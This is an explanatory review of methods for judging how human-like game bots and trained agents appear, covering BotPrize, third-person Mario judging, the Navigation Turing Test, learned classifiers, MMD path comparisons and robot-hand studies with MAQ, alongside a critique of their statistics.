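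The team used simulated evolution to develop a neural network that controlled the bot's fighting. A program made many variants of the network, tested them in combat and built the next generation from the best. It favoured variants that dealt a lot of damage, took little and rarely bumped into walls, and none of these criteria measured how human-like the bot was. Jacob Schrum told UT Austin News that a bot evolved only to win would develop perfect aim, so the team made its aim worse when it moved fast or shot from far away. The network was therefore selected for fighting skill within limits that the team thought were human.

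The team added other behaviour by hand, again based on its own ideas about how people play. Schrum said that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even when this is a bad idea, so the team made UT^2 do the same. The bot also pretended to use the judging gun, since a player who never tagged anyone might have stood out.

### What a score above the human average means

In 2012, judges called human players human 41.4% of the time. They would call a bot human equally often if it behaved exactly as people do. A bot that reliably scored higher would have to differ from people in some way that made judges more likely to call it human.

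Suppose judges call a player human if they see the player chase a fleeing enemy, and a bot otherwise. If people chase in 40% of encounters, they get a humanness rating of 40%, and so does a bot that chases equally often. A bot that always chases gets 100%, even though its behaviour is less like people's. The robot that always played A had a similar advantage when scored by accuracy.

A bot can therefore earn a high rating by matching judges' beliefs about how humans play. The chasing, limited aim and fake tagging in UT^2 all look like examples of this, though some of the beliefs behind them may be true. MirrorBot adapted to the individual judge during the match. This kind of work continued after the contest, when Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva, in *Optimising Humanness*, combined the code of the two best bots of 2014 to make an even more convincing player of the same game.

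The 2012 judges also had trouble recognising people. Gizmodo argued that humans should have scored 100%, so the judges had "utterly failed". The complaint is largely right, although only perfect judges would give people 100%. Judges who tagged at random would give people and bots the same rating, so the gap between the two ratings is the useful measure of the judges' skill. In 2012 the gap was 7 points. The six bots' percentages fit a total of 50 "human" tags out of 146, and that figure alone has a margin of error of almost 8 points, so the judges may have had no ability to tell people from bots.

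The lower ratings on the 2008 scale were all grades of bot, so the top rating means much the same as a "human" tag in 2012. Between the two contests, the share of "human" verdicts rose from 20% to 34% for bots and fell from 68% to 41% for people. Schrum and colleagues describe the gap as gradually closing over the five years, but about two thirds of the narrowing came from judges recognising fewer people as human. Better bots may have caused part of that fall by making judges more suspicious of everyone. The new format probably caused most of it, since the 2008 judges had ten minutes with two opponents and the 2012 judges had to pick out players in a crowded fight.

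### A formula in place of judges

Judges are slow, few and inconsistent, so some researchers have tried to calculate humanness from records of play. Glavin and Madden describe a formula by Gamez and colleagues, whose bot came second in the 2011 contest with a rating of 36%. It averages six statistics:

- how much of the map the player visits
- how long the player stands still
- how varied the player's paths are
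- average health
- number of kills
- number of deaths

Gamez and colleagues found that the formula gave percentages similar to the judges' ratings.

A formula like this takes little effort to use and gives the same answer every time, so it is useful for comparing versions of a bot during development. But six totals leave out nearly everything that the 2008 judges mentioned. A bot could explore as much of the map as people do, and kill and die as often, while hopping on the spot in every fight. A developer who knows the formula can also cheat easily by tuning the bot to those six totals. And if the judges rate people at around 40%, a formula that reproduces their ratings repeats their mistakes.

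*Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* describes another study, in which Acampora and colleagues had bots play capture the flag in the same game. They assumed that a believable bot would have a middling score and play fairly long matches. Judges watched videos and rated the players on a seven-point scale. The most believable bot played the longest match, as they had assumed, but it had the lowest score instead of a middling one.

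### Judging from inside the game and from video

After a year without a contest, BotPrize returned in 2014 with two kinds of judging. In first-person judging, people tagged each other during play, as before. In third-person judging, the organisers recorded the matches and put clips on a crowdsourcing website, where viewers voted on each one. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* lists three judges for the 15-minute matches and twelve for the one-minute clips.

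MirrorBot entered unchanged and won again, three percentage points behind the best human player according to TechRaptor. A second win is better evidence for the bot than another 23 tags in one contest would have been. The result is less informative about the two ways of judging, because the final rating combined them. A bot that fooled the players but not the viewers could get the same total as one that fooled only the viewers.

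That would have been especially interesting to know for MirrorBot, which copies the player in front of it so that the player sees what looks like a response. Someone watching both characters from outside might notice that one keeps repeating what the other has just done.

Togelius and colleagues prefer third-person judging because a viewer has no match to win and can give the task full attention. It also works for single-player games, which have no opponents to act as judges. The study cited earlier in which judges did better from a third-person view supports this preference. However, viewers can't experiment the way the 2008 judge did with his trick for escaping bots.

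They tried it out in December 2010 at a games show in Hong Kong, using a version of *Super Mario Bros*. An audience of 60 people watched recordings of five bots and one human player, each lasting 20 to 30 seconds, and voted after each one:

| Player | "Human" | "Computer" | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 22 | 32 | 6 |
| REALM | 17 | 30 | 13 |
| Erek Speed's bot | 9 | 41 | 10 |
| Robin Baumgarten's bot | 6 | 46 | 8 |
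| Bot that runs and jumps over obstacles | 6 | 48 | 6 |
| Bot that runs and jumps constantly | 0 | 54 | 6 |

REALM follows rules that its makers produced by simulated evolution. Togelius and colleagues describe it as jumping before the edge of a gap, picking up useful items and sometimes turning back, all of which people do. Baumgarten's bot simulates the outcome of each possible action and plays almost perfectly, but nearly everyone recognised it as a machine. Baumgarten's bot had won the main Mario contest, where bots compete on how well they play, in 2009, and REALM had won it in 2010.

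Most of the audience thought the real person was a computer. Among those who decided, 41% voted him human, almost the same as the average for human players in BotPrize two years later. Togelius and colleagues suggest that his skill may have misled people, as skill misled some judges in 2008.

They conclude that third-person judging works. The audience did separate the person from most of the bots. Of the votes on him, 37% were "human", compared with 13% of the votes on the bots. This gap is wider than in BotPrize 2012, but the comparison favours Mario because nobody had built its bots to pass for people. They came from a contest about playing well and from the organisers' own experiments, and some were very crude. The gap was wider still among the expert judges of 2008, who were playing (68% against 20%), and in an older test that Hingston describes, in which judges watched videos of the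 shooter *Quake* and recognised 16 of 18 humans but only 27 of 48 bots. Neither playing nor watching is clearly better for judging on this evidence, because the games, bots and judges also differed. To find out, researchers would have to have both kinds of judge rate the same players, and report the ratings separately.

The human baseline in the Mario test also came from a single player, whom Togelius and colleagues describe as fairly skilled and not inclined to explore. He finished only five votes ahead of REALM. A beginner who fell into the first gap, or a child who stopped to look for hidden coins, might have received far more or far fewer votes.

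## The Navigation Turing Test: human judges and trained classifiers

In BotPrize and the Mario test, judges labelled one player at a time, so a suspicious judge could call nearly everyone a bot. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by showing judges two videos side by side and asking which player was more likely to be human. It also trained classifiers to make the same choice, because developers can't recruit new judges every time they change an agent.

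### Judges and two navigation agents

The task was to walk from one place to another in a commercial combat game by the studio Ninja Theory. Each player started on a small island, jumped to a map about 500 metres long, and headed for one of 16 possible goals. People took 26 seconds on average.

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning, trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, and lost some for dying and for every step they took. Neither agent was rewarded for being human-like or trained on recordings of people. The symbolic agent received only numbers, such as its own position and the direction of the goal. The hybrid agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. Devlin and colleagues expected the image to make the hybrid agent more human-like, since people navigate by sight. Both agents learned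 to reach the goal reliably.

The judges were 60 Microsoft employees in two groups of 30. Each judge watched ten pairs of videos. In six pairs, one video showed a person and the other showed an agent. One group saw the hybrid agent in these pairs, and the other group saw the symbolic agent. The remaining four pairs showed the hybrid agent in one video and the symbolic agent in the other.

| Judges' choice | Group that saw people against the hybrid agent | Group that saw people against the symbolic agent |
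|---|---|---|
| Person over agent | 84% | 77% |
| Hybrid over symbolic agent | 78% | 62% |

Each rate in the top row has a margin of error of about 6 points, so judges clearly did better than chance (50%) for both agents.

The agents rank differently in the two rows. In direct comparisons, judges found the hybrid agent more human-like. But they picked out the person more often when the other video showed the hybrid agent, which suggests the symbolic agent was the better imitation. The seven-point difference barely reached statistical significance, and each group saw only six pairs that included a person. One clumsy human player could have moved either rate by several points. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements may depend on what else a judge has recently seen, which could explain why one group preferred the hybrid agent more strongly than the other.

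### Classifiers in place of judges

Devlin and colleagues trained six classifiers on 100 recordings of people and 198 of agents, labelled by whether a person or an agent was actually playing, not by judges' opinions. They then tested the classifiers on the videos the judges had watched, which came from different players and different saved versions of the agents. In each pair, the classifier chose the video it scored as more human.

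| What the classifier received | Person or agent: correct | Two agents: agreed with most judges | Rank correlation, person–agent pairs | Rank correlation, agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 85% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.24 |
| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 40% | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | 23% | −0.04 | −0.17 |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 43% | 0.22 | −0.06 |
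| Path drawn from above | 58% | 53% | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Video squeezed into one image | 72% | 48% | −0.01 | −0.10 |

Each figure is an average over five training runs. The rank correlations compare how the judges and the classifier ordered the pairs, from clearest to most doubtful. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Devlin and colleagues report high agreement between the best classifiers and the judges on pairs that include a real person. This agreement shows only that the classifiers usually identified the person, because most judges did so in every such pair. There were also only 12 of these pairs, so one pair changes the agreement figure by about eight percentage points.

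The rank correlations are a better test of whether a classifier measures what judges perceive, and the results are poor. With 12 pairs, a correlation must reach almost 0.6 to be statistically significant, and the highest was 0.36. On the eight pairs with two agents, no classifier did noticeably better than chance, and all six correlations were negative. Judges preferred the hybrid agent so often that always picking it would probably have beaten every classifier. Devlin and colleagues acknowledge that predicting these finer judgements is still an unsolved problem.

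The researchers were surprised that the classifiers given only positions did best, since the judges had watched videos. They think the video classifiers overfitted by learning accidental details of the few hundred training recordings. One of the two most accurate classifiers received single positions without their order, so it had no information about speed, turning or smoothness. It must have relied on where people and agents went, perhaps because the agents cut corners more closely. The judges almost certainly reached their verdicts in a different way.

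### Why a perfect classifier can be a poor measure

None of the six classifiers separated people from agents perfectly, but even a perfect one might say little about how human an agent looks. Suppose the training data has equal numbers of human and agent paths. The best possible classifier then gives path x this probability of being human:

P(human | x) = h(x) / ( h(x) + a(x) )

where h(x) is how often people produce that path and a(x) is how often the training agents do.

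The agents in the 2021 study could turn only by 30, 45 or 90 degrees at a time. If people's turns never match those angles exactly, h(x) is zero for every path that contains one of those angles, and the classifier can identify every agent from its turns alone. It gives a probability of zero both to an agent that scrapes along walls and to one that most viewers would take for a person. A real network would give the two agents slightly different numbers, but training pushes both towards zero and does nothing to keep them in a meaningful order.

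Recordings of humans and agents may differ in ways that have nothing to do with behaviour. The human players had to stop each recording by hand, so their characters stood still at the end. Devlin and colleagues cut the last one to three seconds of those videos. Without this cut, a classifier could have scored very well just by checking whether the character stopped.

The score also depends on which agents were in the training data. A new agent that turns by 18 degrees could receive a high score because none of the old agents did that, even if people don't do it either. Its developers would then wrongly conclude that it had become more human-like. Devlin and colleagues advise against using such a classifier as a reward for training agents, because the agents could learn to exploit its weaknesses.

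### Detecting bots in a war game

Świechowski and Ślęzak gave far more data to the network they trained to tell people from bots in their tactical war game. It received up to 250 successive states of a match. Each state included six map layers, which showed things like obstacles and each unit's health, and ten numbers per player, such as damage dealt, damage to the player's own side and grenades used.

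The full network had an F1 score of 0.92. A version with only the numbers scored 0.88, and one with only the maps scored 0.59. How players used their weapons therefore seems to have been more revealing than where they placed their units. An earlier model that used 20 summary numbers per match had scored 0.58, but it learned from only 800 matches, so the new network's design may not account for all of the improvement.

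All the bots in these matches ran the same program, which used a scoring formula to give each unit an order and tree search to find a way to carry it out. A network trained on those matches learns what distinguishes that program from those players. Damage to the player's own side is a likely clue, because the program would shoot its own units. The network may also have learned the habits of particular people. Devlin and colleagues tested on players who were not in the training data, but Świechowski and Ślęzak split their data by match and don't mention keeping players separate.

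None of this matters much for catching bots on a site that bans them if the same program keeps turning up, because any clue that identifies it is useful. It matters more for Świechowski and Ślęzak's other suggestion, using the network for quality control. Developers would improve their bots until the network classified them as human, then retrain the network and start again. Retraining would deal with bots that had only exploited a gap in the old network. But the result would be a bot that is hard for networks to detect, and since no people judged the matches, nobody knows how closely the network's classifications agree with human judgments.

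### An agent built to look human

In *How Humans Perceive Human-like Behavior in Video Game Navigation*, Zuniga, Milani and colleagues (2022) studied judges' comments on a navigation agent. They reported that judges could not reliably tell the agent from a person. In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) then described how they had built such an agent and tested the claim statistically.

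They began by watching videos of the symbolic and hybrid agents, and noticed three faults. The agents swung the camera wildly or turned suddenly, they often ran into walls, and they sometimes moved too slowly. Milani and colleagues kept the hybrid agent's design but added a penalty for each fault:

| Fault | New penalty |
|---|---|
| Camera swings and sudden turns | A penalty when the camera angle changes by more than a set amount |
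| Running into walls | 0.05 per collision |
| Moving too slowly | 0.01 per step that covers too little ground |

Reaching the goal earned 1 point, so twenty collisions cancelled it out. The new agent could also turn by six different angles to each side instead of three, the smallest being 18 degrees. It still learned nothing from human recordings. Its human-likeness came from the developers' own ideas of what looked wrong, as did the limits on UT^2's aim. All three agents took about 60 steps to reach the goal, so differences in skill can't explain the judges' verdicts.

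The judges this time were paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Each one watched six pairs of videos, always a person against the same kind of agent:

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67% to 100% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 83% | 83% to 100% |
| New agent | 92 | 50% | 50% to 50% |

Milani and colleagues calculated the intervals by bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the judges' scores and calculating the median of each. An agent passed if its interval included 50%, and only the new agent passed.

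### How strong the evidence for passing is

The median is too coarse here for an interval from 50% to 50% to indicate a precise result. A judge who answers six questions can only score a whole number from 0 to 6, and the median judge will get three right over a wide range of true detection rates. For example, if every judge picks out the person 57% of the time, the expected median is still three out of six.

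The criterion is therefore easy to meet. If the 92 judges were equally skilled and answered independently, an agent they detected 60% of the time would pass in about four out of five studies, and one they detected 65% of the time would pass in about one out of seven. The actual result was probably closer to chance than the criterion requires. A quarter of the judges scored 33% or less and a quarter scored 67% or more, which is what one would expect if average accuracy were between 45% and 55%.

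The number of verdicts also seems adequate. Ninety-two judges gave 552 verdicts, for which the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 points. If the verdicts were independent and half of them were correct, the whole interval would fall within 45% to 55%.

They were not independent, though, because every judge watched the same six pairs. Suppose the person keeps bumping into things in three of the pairs and the agent does in the other three, and every judge picks the less clumsy one as the human. Every judge then scores exactly 50%, even though they all agree and easily see a difference.

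Six pairs is also a small sample of how an agent moves. If accuracy varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error on the agent's overall detection rate would be about 21 points, and adding judges could not reduce it. Milani and colleagues checked their result by repeatedly drawing 50 of the 92 judges, which gave an average interval of 44% to 63%. This check doesn't show how the result would change with other videos.

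They did at least choose their videos at random from each agent's runs. In *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026), a study of simulated robot hands, evaluators instead watched clips drawn from the five best of each agent's 25 runs, so the test measures how human an agent looks when it performs well.

The wording of the question may have brought accuracy closer to 50%. Milani and colleagues asked which video "navigates more like a human would in the real world" because they wanted convincing characters, not characters that players would mistake for other players. Some judges took the wording literally, and one objected that a jump in one of the videos would badly hurt a real person. Others thought about how somebody with a keyboard would steer the character. Of 53 comments that the researchers checked, 11 referred to playing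 a game, 2 clearly referred to real life, and the rest were unclear. A judge who thinks about real life may have good reason to choose the agent, since people do things in games that they wouldn't do in real life.

However, the judges of the two older agents answered the same question with a median accuracy of 83%, so confusion about the question can't explain much of the fall to 50%. The comparison between the agents is good evidence that the new penalties and finer turns made the agent look more human. It is still unknown whether people could tell it apart from a human over a larger set of videos.

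Judges were also poor at knowing when they were guessing. Those who assessed the new agent were about as confident in their verdicts as those who assessed the symbolic one, and on average they called themselves "somewhat certain". Gaming experience made no measurable difference to accuracy.

### The cues that judges cited

Every judge also had to explain each choice. Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of these explanations, from the studies of the hybrid agent and the new one, into six categories:

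- smoothness of movement or of the camera
- whether the character seemed to know where it was going
- whether it avoided collisions
- whether it responded sensibly to its surroundings, for example by staying on a path
- a general feeling that the judge could not explain
- similarity to how the judge plays

Smoothness was the most common reason judges gave, making up about 40% of the reasons for calling a video human-like and 49% of the reasons for calling one less human-like. The other main reasons were purpose and response to surroundings. Pauses had no separate category, and the researchers had cut the moments at the end when human players stopped, so the study doesn't show how much hesitation matters.

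People gave much the same reasons for their judgements whichever agent they had watched. Looking for jerky movement helps judges identify an agent that moves that way, but not one that was penalised for it throughout training. The new agent passed by avoiding the signs judges look for, much as the successful BotPrize bots did.

The more accurate judges tended to describe people as smooth, while the less accurate ones more often took smoothness as a sign of a machine. Milani and colleagues think the less accurate judges expected an artificial agent to move perfectly. They may be right, but grouping judges by accuracy also creates some of the difference. Most of the accurate judges had probably watched the hybrid agent, which was jerkier than a person, so anyone who associated smoothness with people would have done well.

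The judges could replay a video but could not step into the agent's path to see how it reacted. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 15 people played against several agents before judging them, and some said that agents felt more human when they adapted to the player. Judges can't see this adaptation in a video of someone walking alone. Judging during play continues in BotPrize's *Unity FPS · Human-Like AI Challenge*, where people scored 88% and 72% for humanness in the 2026 results and bots scored 42% and 14%.

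### Comparing whole sets of paths

*Human-Like Navigation Behavior* (Colbert and Saeedi, 2022) tested whether pieces of recorded paths from people and from an agent could have come from the same source, without using judges or a trained classifier. Each piece was 4 to 32 time steps long, and all were moved to the same starting point so that their place on the map no longer mattered.

Their measure of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It requires a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical pieces and falls towards 0 as they become more different. If x and x′ are pieces of human paths, and y and y′ are pieces of agent paths, then:

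MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The formula compares how similar the pieces are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Suppose there are only two kinds of piece, straight and turning, and k is 1 for two of the same kind and 0 otherwise. People go straight 70% of the time and the agent 90%. Two human pieces match 58% of the time, two agent pieces 82%, and a human piece and an agent piece 66%. The result is 0.58 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would be zero if the agent went straight as often as people do.

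Small differences also arise by chance, and researchers usually account for this with a permutation test. They pool all the pieces, split them at random into two groups and measure the distance between the groups. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the one between the original groups.

Colbert and Saeedi found this test too sensitive for ranking agents because the p-values were almost always zero, so they changed it. They repeatedly draw small samples, for example 250 human pieces and 250 agent pieces, and record the distance between the two samples each time. The tenth percentile of these distances is the threshold. They then repeatedly draw both samples from the mixed pool, and the score is the share of these new distances that exceed the threshold. The score is about 90% if people and the agent move identically, and it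 falls to zero as they diverge.

Colbert and Saeedi call the score a p-value, but it can't be read like an ordinary one because it depends on the chosen distance threshold. On the recordings from the 2021 study, the hybrid agent scored about 20% with the threshold at the tenth percentile, which would normally mean no significant difference from people. With the threshold at the median, the same agent scored under 2%. Scores are therefore comparable only when they are calculated with the same settings.

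With the original threshold, random halves of the human recordings scored about 90% against each other, the hybrid agent scored about 20% against people, and the symbolic agent about 8%. The order of the agents matches the judges' direct comparisons and stayed the same for every length of piece. However, with only two agents, chance alone would give the right order half the time. The order also differs from the one given by the judges' detection rates, which placed the symbolic agent closer to people. The classifiers failed to predict which agent judges would prefer, but they had to do so for eight separate pairs of videos, which is a harder task.

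Colbert and Saeedi also built a maze game, in which players collect tokens and avoid enemies. They recorded two people, an agent trained by reinforcement learning and a scripted bot that always went for the nearest token:

| Comparison | Score, across lengths of piece |
|---|---|
| One person with the other | 69% to 79% |
| Learned agent with both people pooled | 74% to 78% |
| Scripted bot with both people pooled | 0% |

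The learned agent seems about as close to people as people are to each other. But pooling the two people's data gives the agent an advantage. If it copied one of them exactly, its MMD from the pool would be half the MMD between the two people. No judges watched this agent either, so nobody knows whether it would have looked human to them.

The scripted bot hit walls much less often than the people did, 0.16 times per section of maze against 0.46 and 0.75. Judges who treat collisions as a sign of a machine would therefore have been misled in this game. One judge in *Navigates Like Me* instead took a brief bump into a wall to suggest a distracted human player.

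### What each kind of judge can detect

People respond to what they notice and believe to be human. A classifier responds to whatever separated people from agents in its training data, noticeable or not. The MMD test responds to how often each kind of short movement occurs, and isn't affected by anyone's beliefs or by which other agents exist. Three imaginary agents show how far the verdicts could differ:

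| Agent | People watching one pair of videos | Classifier scoring one path at a time | MMD on short pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves like a person but turns only by fixed angles | Probably fooled | May detect it every time | Small difference |
| Makes human-like short movements but wanders without a destination | Would probably notice | Detects it if the training agents wandered too | Little or no difference |
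| Replays the same human recording every time | Fooled | Probably fooled | Detects the lack of variety |

The wandering agent passes the MMD test because the test doesn't account for the order of the pieces. Colbert and Saeedi found their results hardly changed between pieces of 4 and 32 steps, and say much longer pieces may be worth trying. The longest human recording from the 2021 study had about 1,900 steps, so even a 32-step piece shows little about where somebody is heading.

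The agent that replays one recording fools people because each video, taken alone, shows human behaviour. To catch it, judges would have to watch several runs towards the same goal and notice that they were identical. Neither navigation study had its judges compare several runs by one agent with several runs by people.

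## Simulated robot hands scored by trajectory distance and by human viewers

In the navigation studies, only two agents were both judged by people and measured for distance from human paths, too few to tell whether the two measures agree. Two studies of a simulated robot hand offer a better test. They scored seven agents in 2025 and ten in 2026 on task success, distance from human movements, and whether viewers took them for people.

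### The hand and its tasks

The tasks come from *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017). Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 joints, has to open a latched door, hammer a nail into a board, turn a pen to a given angle, or carry a ball to a target. Each task comes with 25 successful demonstrations, which a person recorded by steering the simulated hand while wearing a sensor glove and a virtual reality headset.

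Reinforcement learning has trouble with these tasks if the agent is rewarded only for finishing, because random movements almost never open a door. When Rajeswaran and colleagues added rewards for partial progress, one algorithm learned all four tasks, but it gripped the hammer strangely and unlatched the door with its wrist. The reward for an open door is the same however the hand opens it, so it doesn't favour a human grip. Agents that also learned from the demonstrations moved more naturally, although the researchers judged this only by watching videos.

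### How MAQ limits the agent

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, restricted the agent to movements modelled on the demonstrations. Their method, macro action quantization (MAQ), has three steps:

1. Cut the demonstrations into overlapping segments of nine consecutive actions.
2. Train a neural network to compress each segment, along with the situation in which it began, into one of 16 codes, and to rebuild the movement from the code and the situation.
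3. Let a reinforcement learning algorithm choose codes instead of joint positions. The network turns each code into nine actions, and the hand carries out all nine before the algorithm chooses again.

The agent still learns from rewards, but it never has more than 16 movements to choose from. In situations unlike any in the demonstrations, the network has to extrapolate and may produce movements a person would not make.

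Guo and colleagues added MAQ to three algorithms. SAC learns only from its own attempts, RLPD learns from an equal mix of demonstrations and its own attempts, and IQL learns first from the demonstrations and then from its own attempts. With SAC, they used eight codes and segments of eight actions. They also trained a behaviour cloning agent, which imitates the demonstrations without using any reward.

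*Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* introduces HiMAQ, a hierarchical version of MAQ. With IQL and RLPD, the agent picks one of 64 fine codes, which the network replaces with the nearest of 16 coarse codes before producing the movement, so the agent still has at most 16 different movements in any situation. When the researchers let HiMAQ+RLPD choose directly among the coarse codes, its success rate fell from 61% to 51%, about the same as MAQ+RLPD's 52%. Most of the improvement over MAQ therefore seems to come from the fine codes making learning easier rather than from better movements.

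### Two distances between movements

Dynamic time warping (DTW) compares two paths while allowing for differences in timing. It matches each point on one path to one or more points on the other, keeps both in order, and adds up the differences between matched points. The distance is the smallest total that any such matching gives. For paths x and y, a program can build it up point by point:

D(i, j) = |xᵢ − yⱼ| + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1)

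The Wasserstein distance compares how much time two paths spend in each place, ignoring the order in which they visit those places. It is the least work needed to turn one path's distribution of time into the other's, where work is the share of time moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

Suppose a person raises a hand through heights 0, 1, 2 and 3, one per time step. Three agents do the following:

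| Agent's path | What the agent does | DTW | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | Waits, then copies the person | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1, 3 | Starts late and skips a height | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | Makes the movement backwards | 8 | 0 |

For the agent in the second row, DTW matches the person's 0 to both of the agent's zeros, 1 to 1 and 3 to 3. The person's 2 has no exact match and adds 1 to the distance. For the Wasserstein distance, the agent spends an extra quarter of the time at height 0 and never reaches height 2. Moving a quarter of the time from 0 to 1, and another quarter from 1 to 2, gives a distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.

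DTW therefore misses hesitation, and the Wasserstein distance misses a movement made in the wrong order, as the maximum mean discrepancy can in the navigation study. Both robot hand studies computed each distance for states (the positions of the hand and objects) and for actions (the commands to the joints). They then rescaled the results:

score = 1 − (agent's distance − human distance) / (random agent's distance − human distance)

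An agent that moves at random scores 0, and an agent that is as close to the test demonstrations as they are to each other scores 1. Each task has only three test demonstrations, because the other 22 went into training.

A typical person would score well below 1. For the door task, Guo and colleagues list a DTW distance of 193 for the test demonstrations and 285 for the training demonstrations, although people performed both sets. The lower figure probably includes each test demonstration's distance of zero from itself, which would account for a third of the comparisons. The last row of the next table uses the training distances to estimate people's scores.

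### Success and distance

These are averages over the four tasks, with both distances computed on states:

| Agent | Success | DTW score | Wasserstein score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 11% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| SAC | 19% | −0.49 | −0.17 |
| IQL | 14% | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| RLPD | 68% | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| MAQ+SAC | 28% | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MAQ+IQL | 39% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| MAQ+RLPD | 52% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
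| HiMAQ+SAC | 32% | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| HiMAQ+IQL | 68% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| HiMAQ+RLPD | 61% | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People (training demonstrations) | 100% | 0.62 | 0.70 |

MAQ brought all three algorithms much closer to human movement, though it lowered RLPD's success by 16 points. Without MAQ, SAC was further from human movement than random movement was.

MAQ+IQL and HiMAQ+IQL have smaller DTW distances to the test demonstrations than other people do. This can happen when an agent moves near the middle of the human paths. For example, if three people reach for points spaced evenly around a centre and 10 cm from it, their points are about 17 cm apart, but an agent that reaches for the centre is 10 cm from each. People still score higher than every agent on the Wasserstein distance.

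In the hammer task, the distance scores were a poor guide to success. MAQ+IQL and MAQ+SAC never drove the nail fully in, yet their DTW scores were 0.64 and 0.61. RLPD succeeded every time and scored −0.03. This is partly because people took 451 time steps on average, while the simulation stops an agent after 200. When Guo and colleagues raised the limit to 450, MAQ+RLPD's success rate rose from 56% to 72%. But HiMAQ+IQL succeeded 87% of the time with a DTW score of 0.68, only slightly higher than MAQ+IQL's 0.64.

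Behaviour cloning, which learns only to copy people, ended up further from them than every agent with MAQ. Rajeswaran and colleagues had already found that cloned policies usually fail, because small errors take the hand into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. Their cloned agent could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) adds that people may act on what happened earlier as well as what they currently see, which a policy given only the current state can't reproduce.

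Longer segments should help with both problems, but they explain only part of MAQ's effect. With segments of a single action, MAQ+RLPD had a DTW score of 0.46, compared with 0.10 for RLPD. Segments of nine actions raised the score to 0.56 and the success rate from 25% to 52%. So most of the gain in similarity came from limiting the agent to human-like actions, and the longer segments mainly helped it finish the task.

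### What viewers thought

Viewers in each study judged videos in two tests. In the Turing test, they saw a human demonstration beside an agent's video and tried to pick the human. The pass rate is the share of trials in which they picked the agent, and random guessing would give 50%. In the ranking test, viewers chose the more human-like of two videos, both of which could show agents. An agent's win rate is the share of its comparisons in which viewers chose its video. The 2025 study had 19 viewers and the 2026 study had 22.

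| Player | Pass rate, 2025 | Pass rate, 2026 | Win rate, 2025 | Win rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24% | 24% | 43% | – |
| SAC | 19% | 18% | 14% | – |
| IQL | 13% | 13% | 38% | – |
| RLPD | 24% | 25% | 38% | – |
| MAQ+SAC | 34% | 33% | 61% | 38% |
| MAQ+IQL | 32% | 32% | 61% | 36% |
| MAQ+RLPD | 39% | 37% | 71% | 48% |
| HiMAQ+SAC | – | 34% | – | 52% |
| HiMAQ+IQL | – | 38% | – | 51% |
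| HiMAQ+RLPD | – | 43% | – | 54% |
| People | – | – | 74% | 71% |

MAQ made every algorithm more human-like, both by trajectory distance and in viewers' judgement. But the two measures ranked the MAQ agents differently. MAQ+IQL was closest to the human paths in 2025, yet it had the lowest pass rate of the three. In their comments in the 2026 study, viewers said that IQL-based agents touched objects with mechanical precision and that failures made SAC-based agents recognisable as machines. They found the gradual approach of the RLPD agents more natural.

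Success alone did not convince viewers either. RLPD opened the door in 96% of runs, but it pressed the handle with the back of its hand. It also drove the nail in with one blow, but viewers expected a person to aim and strike several times. In 2025, RLPD passed as human no more often than behaviour cloning, which rarely completed a task.

The agreement between viewers and distances may partly result from how the 2026 researchers chose the clips. They picked each agent's best runs using a score that combined success with human-likeness. If that score measured human-likeness by trajectory distance, viewers saw only runs that already did well on it.

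The samples are also small. In 2025 each agent received 76 verdicts in the Turing test, so MAQ+RLPD's 39% has a margin of error of about 11 points. In 2026 each viewer judged 24 pairs. Even if all of these pairs involved the six agents with MAQ or HiMAQ, HiMAQ+RLPD's six-point lead over MAQ+RLPD would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The pass rates of the seven older agents are all within two points of their 2025 values, which is closer than one would expect from new samples of this size, so the two sets of figures may not be independent.

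The 2026 ranking gives better evidence for HiMAQ. With SAC and IQL, HiMAQ's win rate was about 15 percentage points higher than MAQ's, which is more than the margin of error of about 12 points. With RLPD, the lead was again only six points.

### Why a win rate is not a pass rate

In the slides for their talk, Guo and colleagues call their agent "nearly indistinguishable from humans" and report that MAQ+RLPD won 71% of its ranking comparisons, while people won 74% of theirs. But when viewers in the same study compared the agent directly with a person, they identified the human 61% of the time.

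A win rate averages over all of an agent's opponents, most of which were other agents. Suppose the ranking has a person, one good agent and six clumsy agents. Viewers prefer the person to the good agent 60% of the time, and prefer either of them to each clumsy agent 76% of the time. The win rates are then:

person = (60 + 6 × 76) / 7 = 74%

good agent = (40 + 6 × 76) / 7 = 71%

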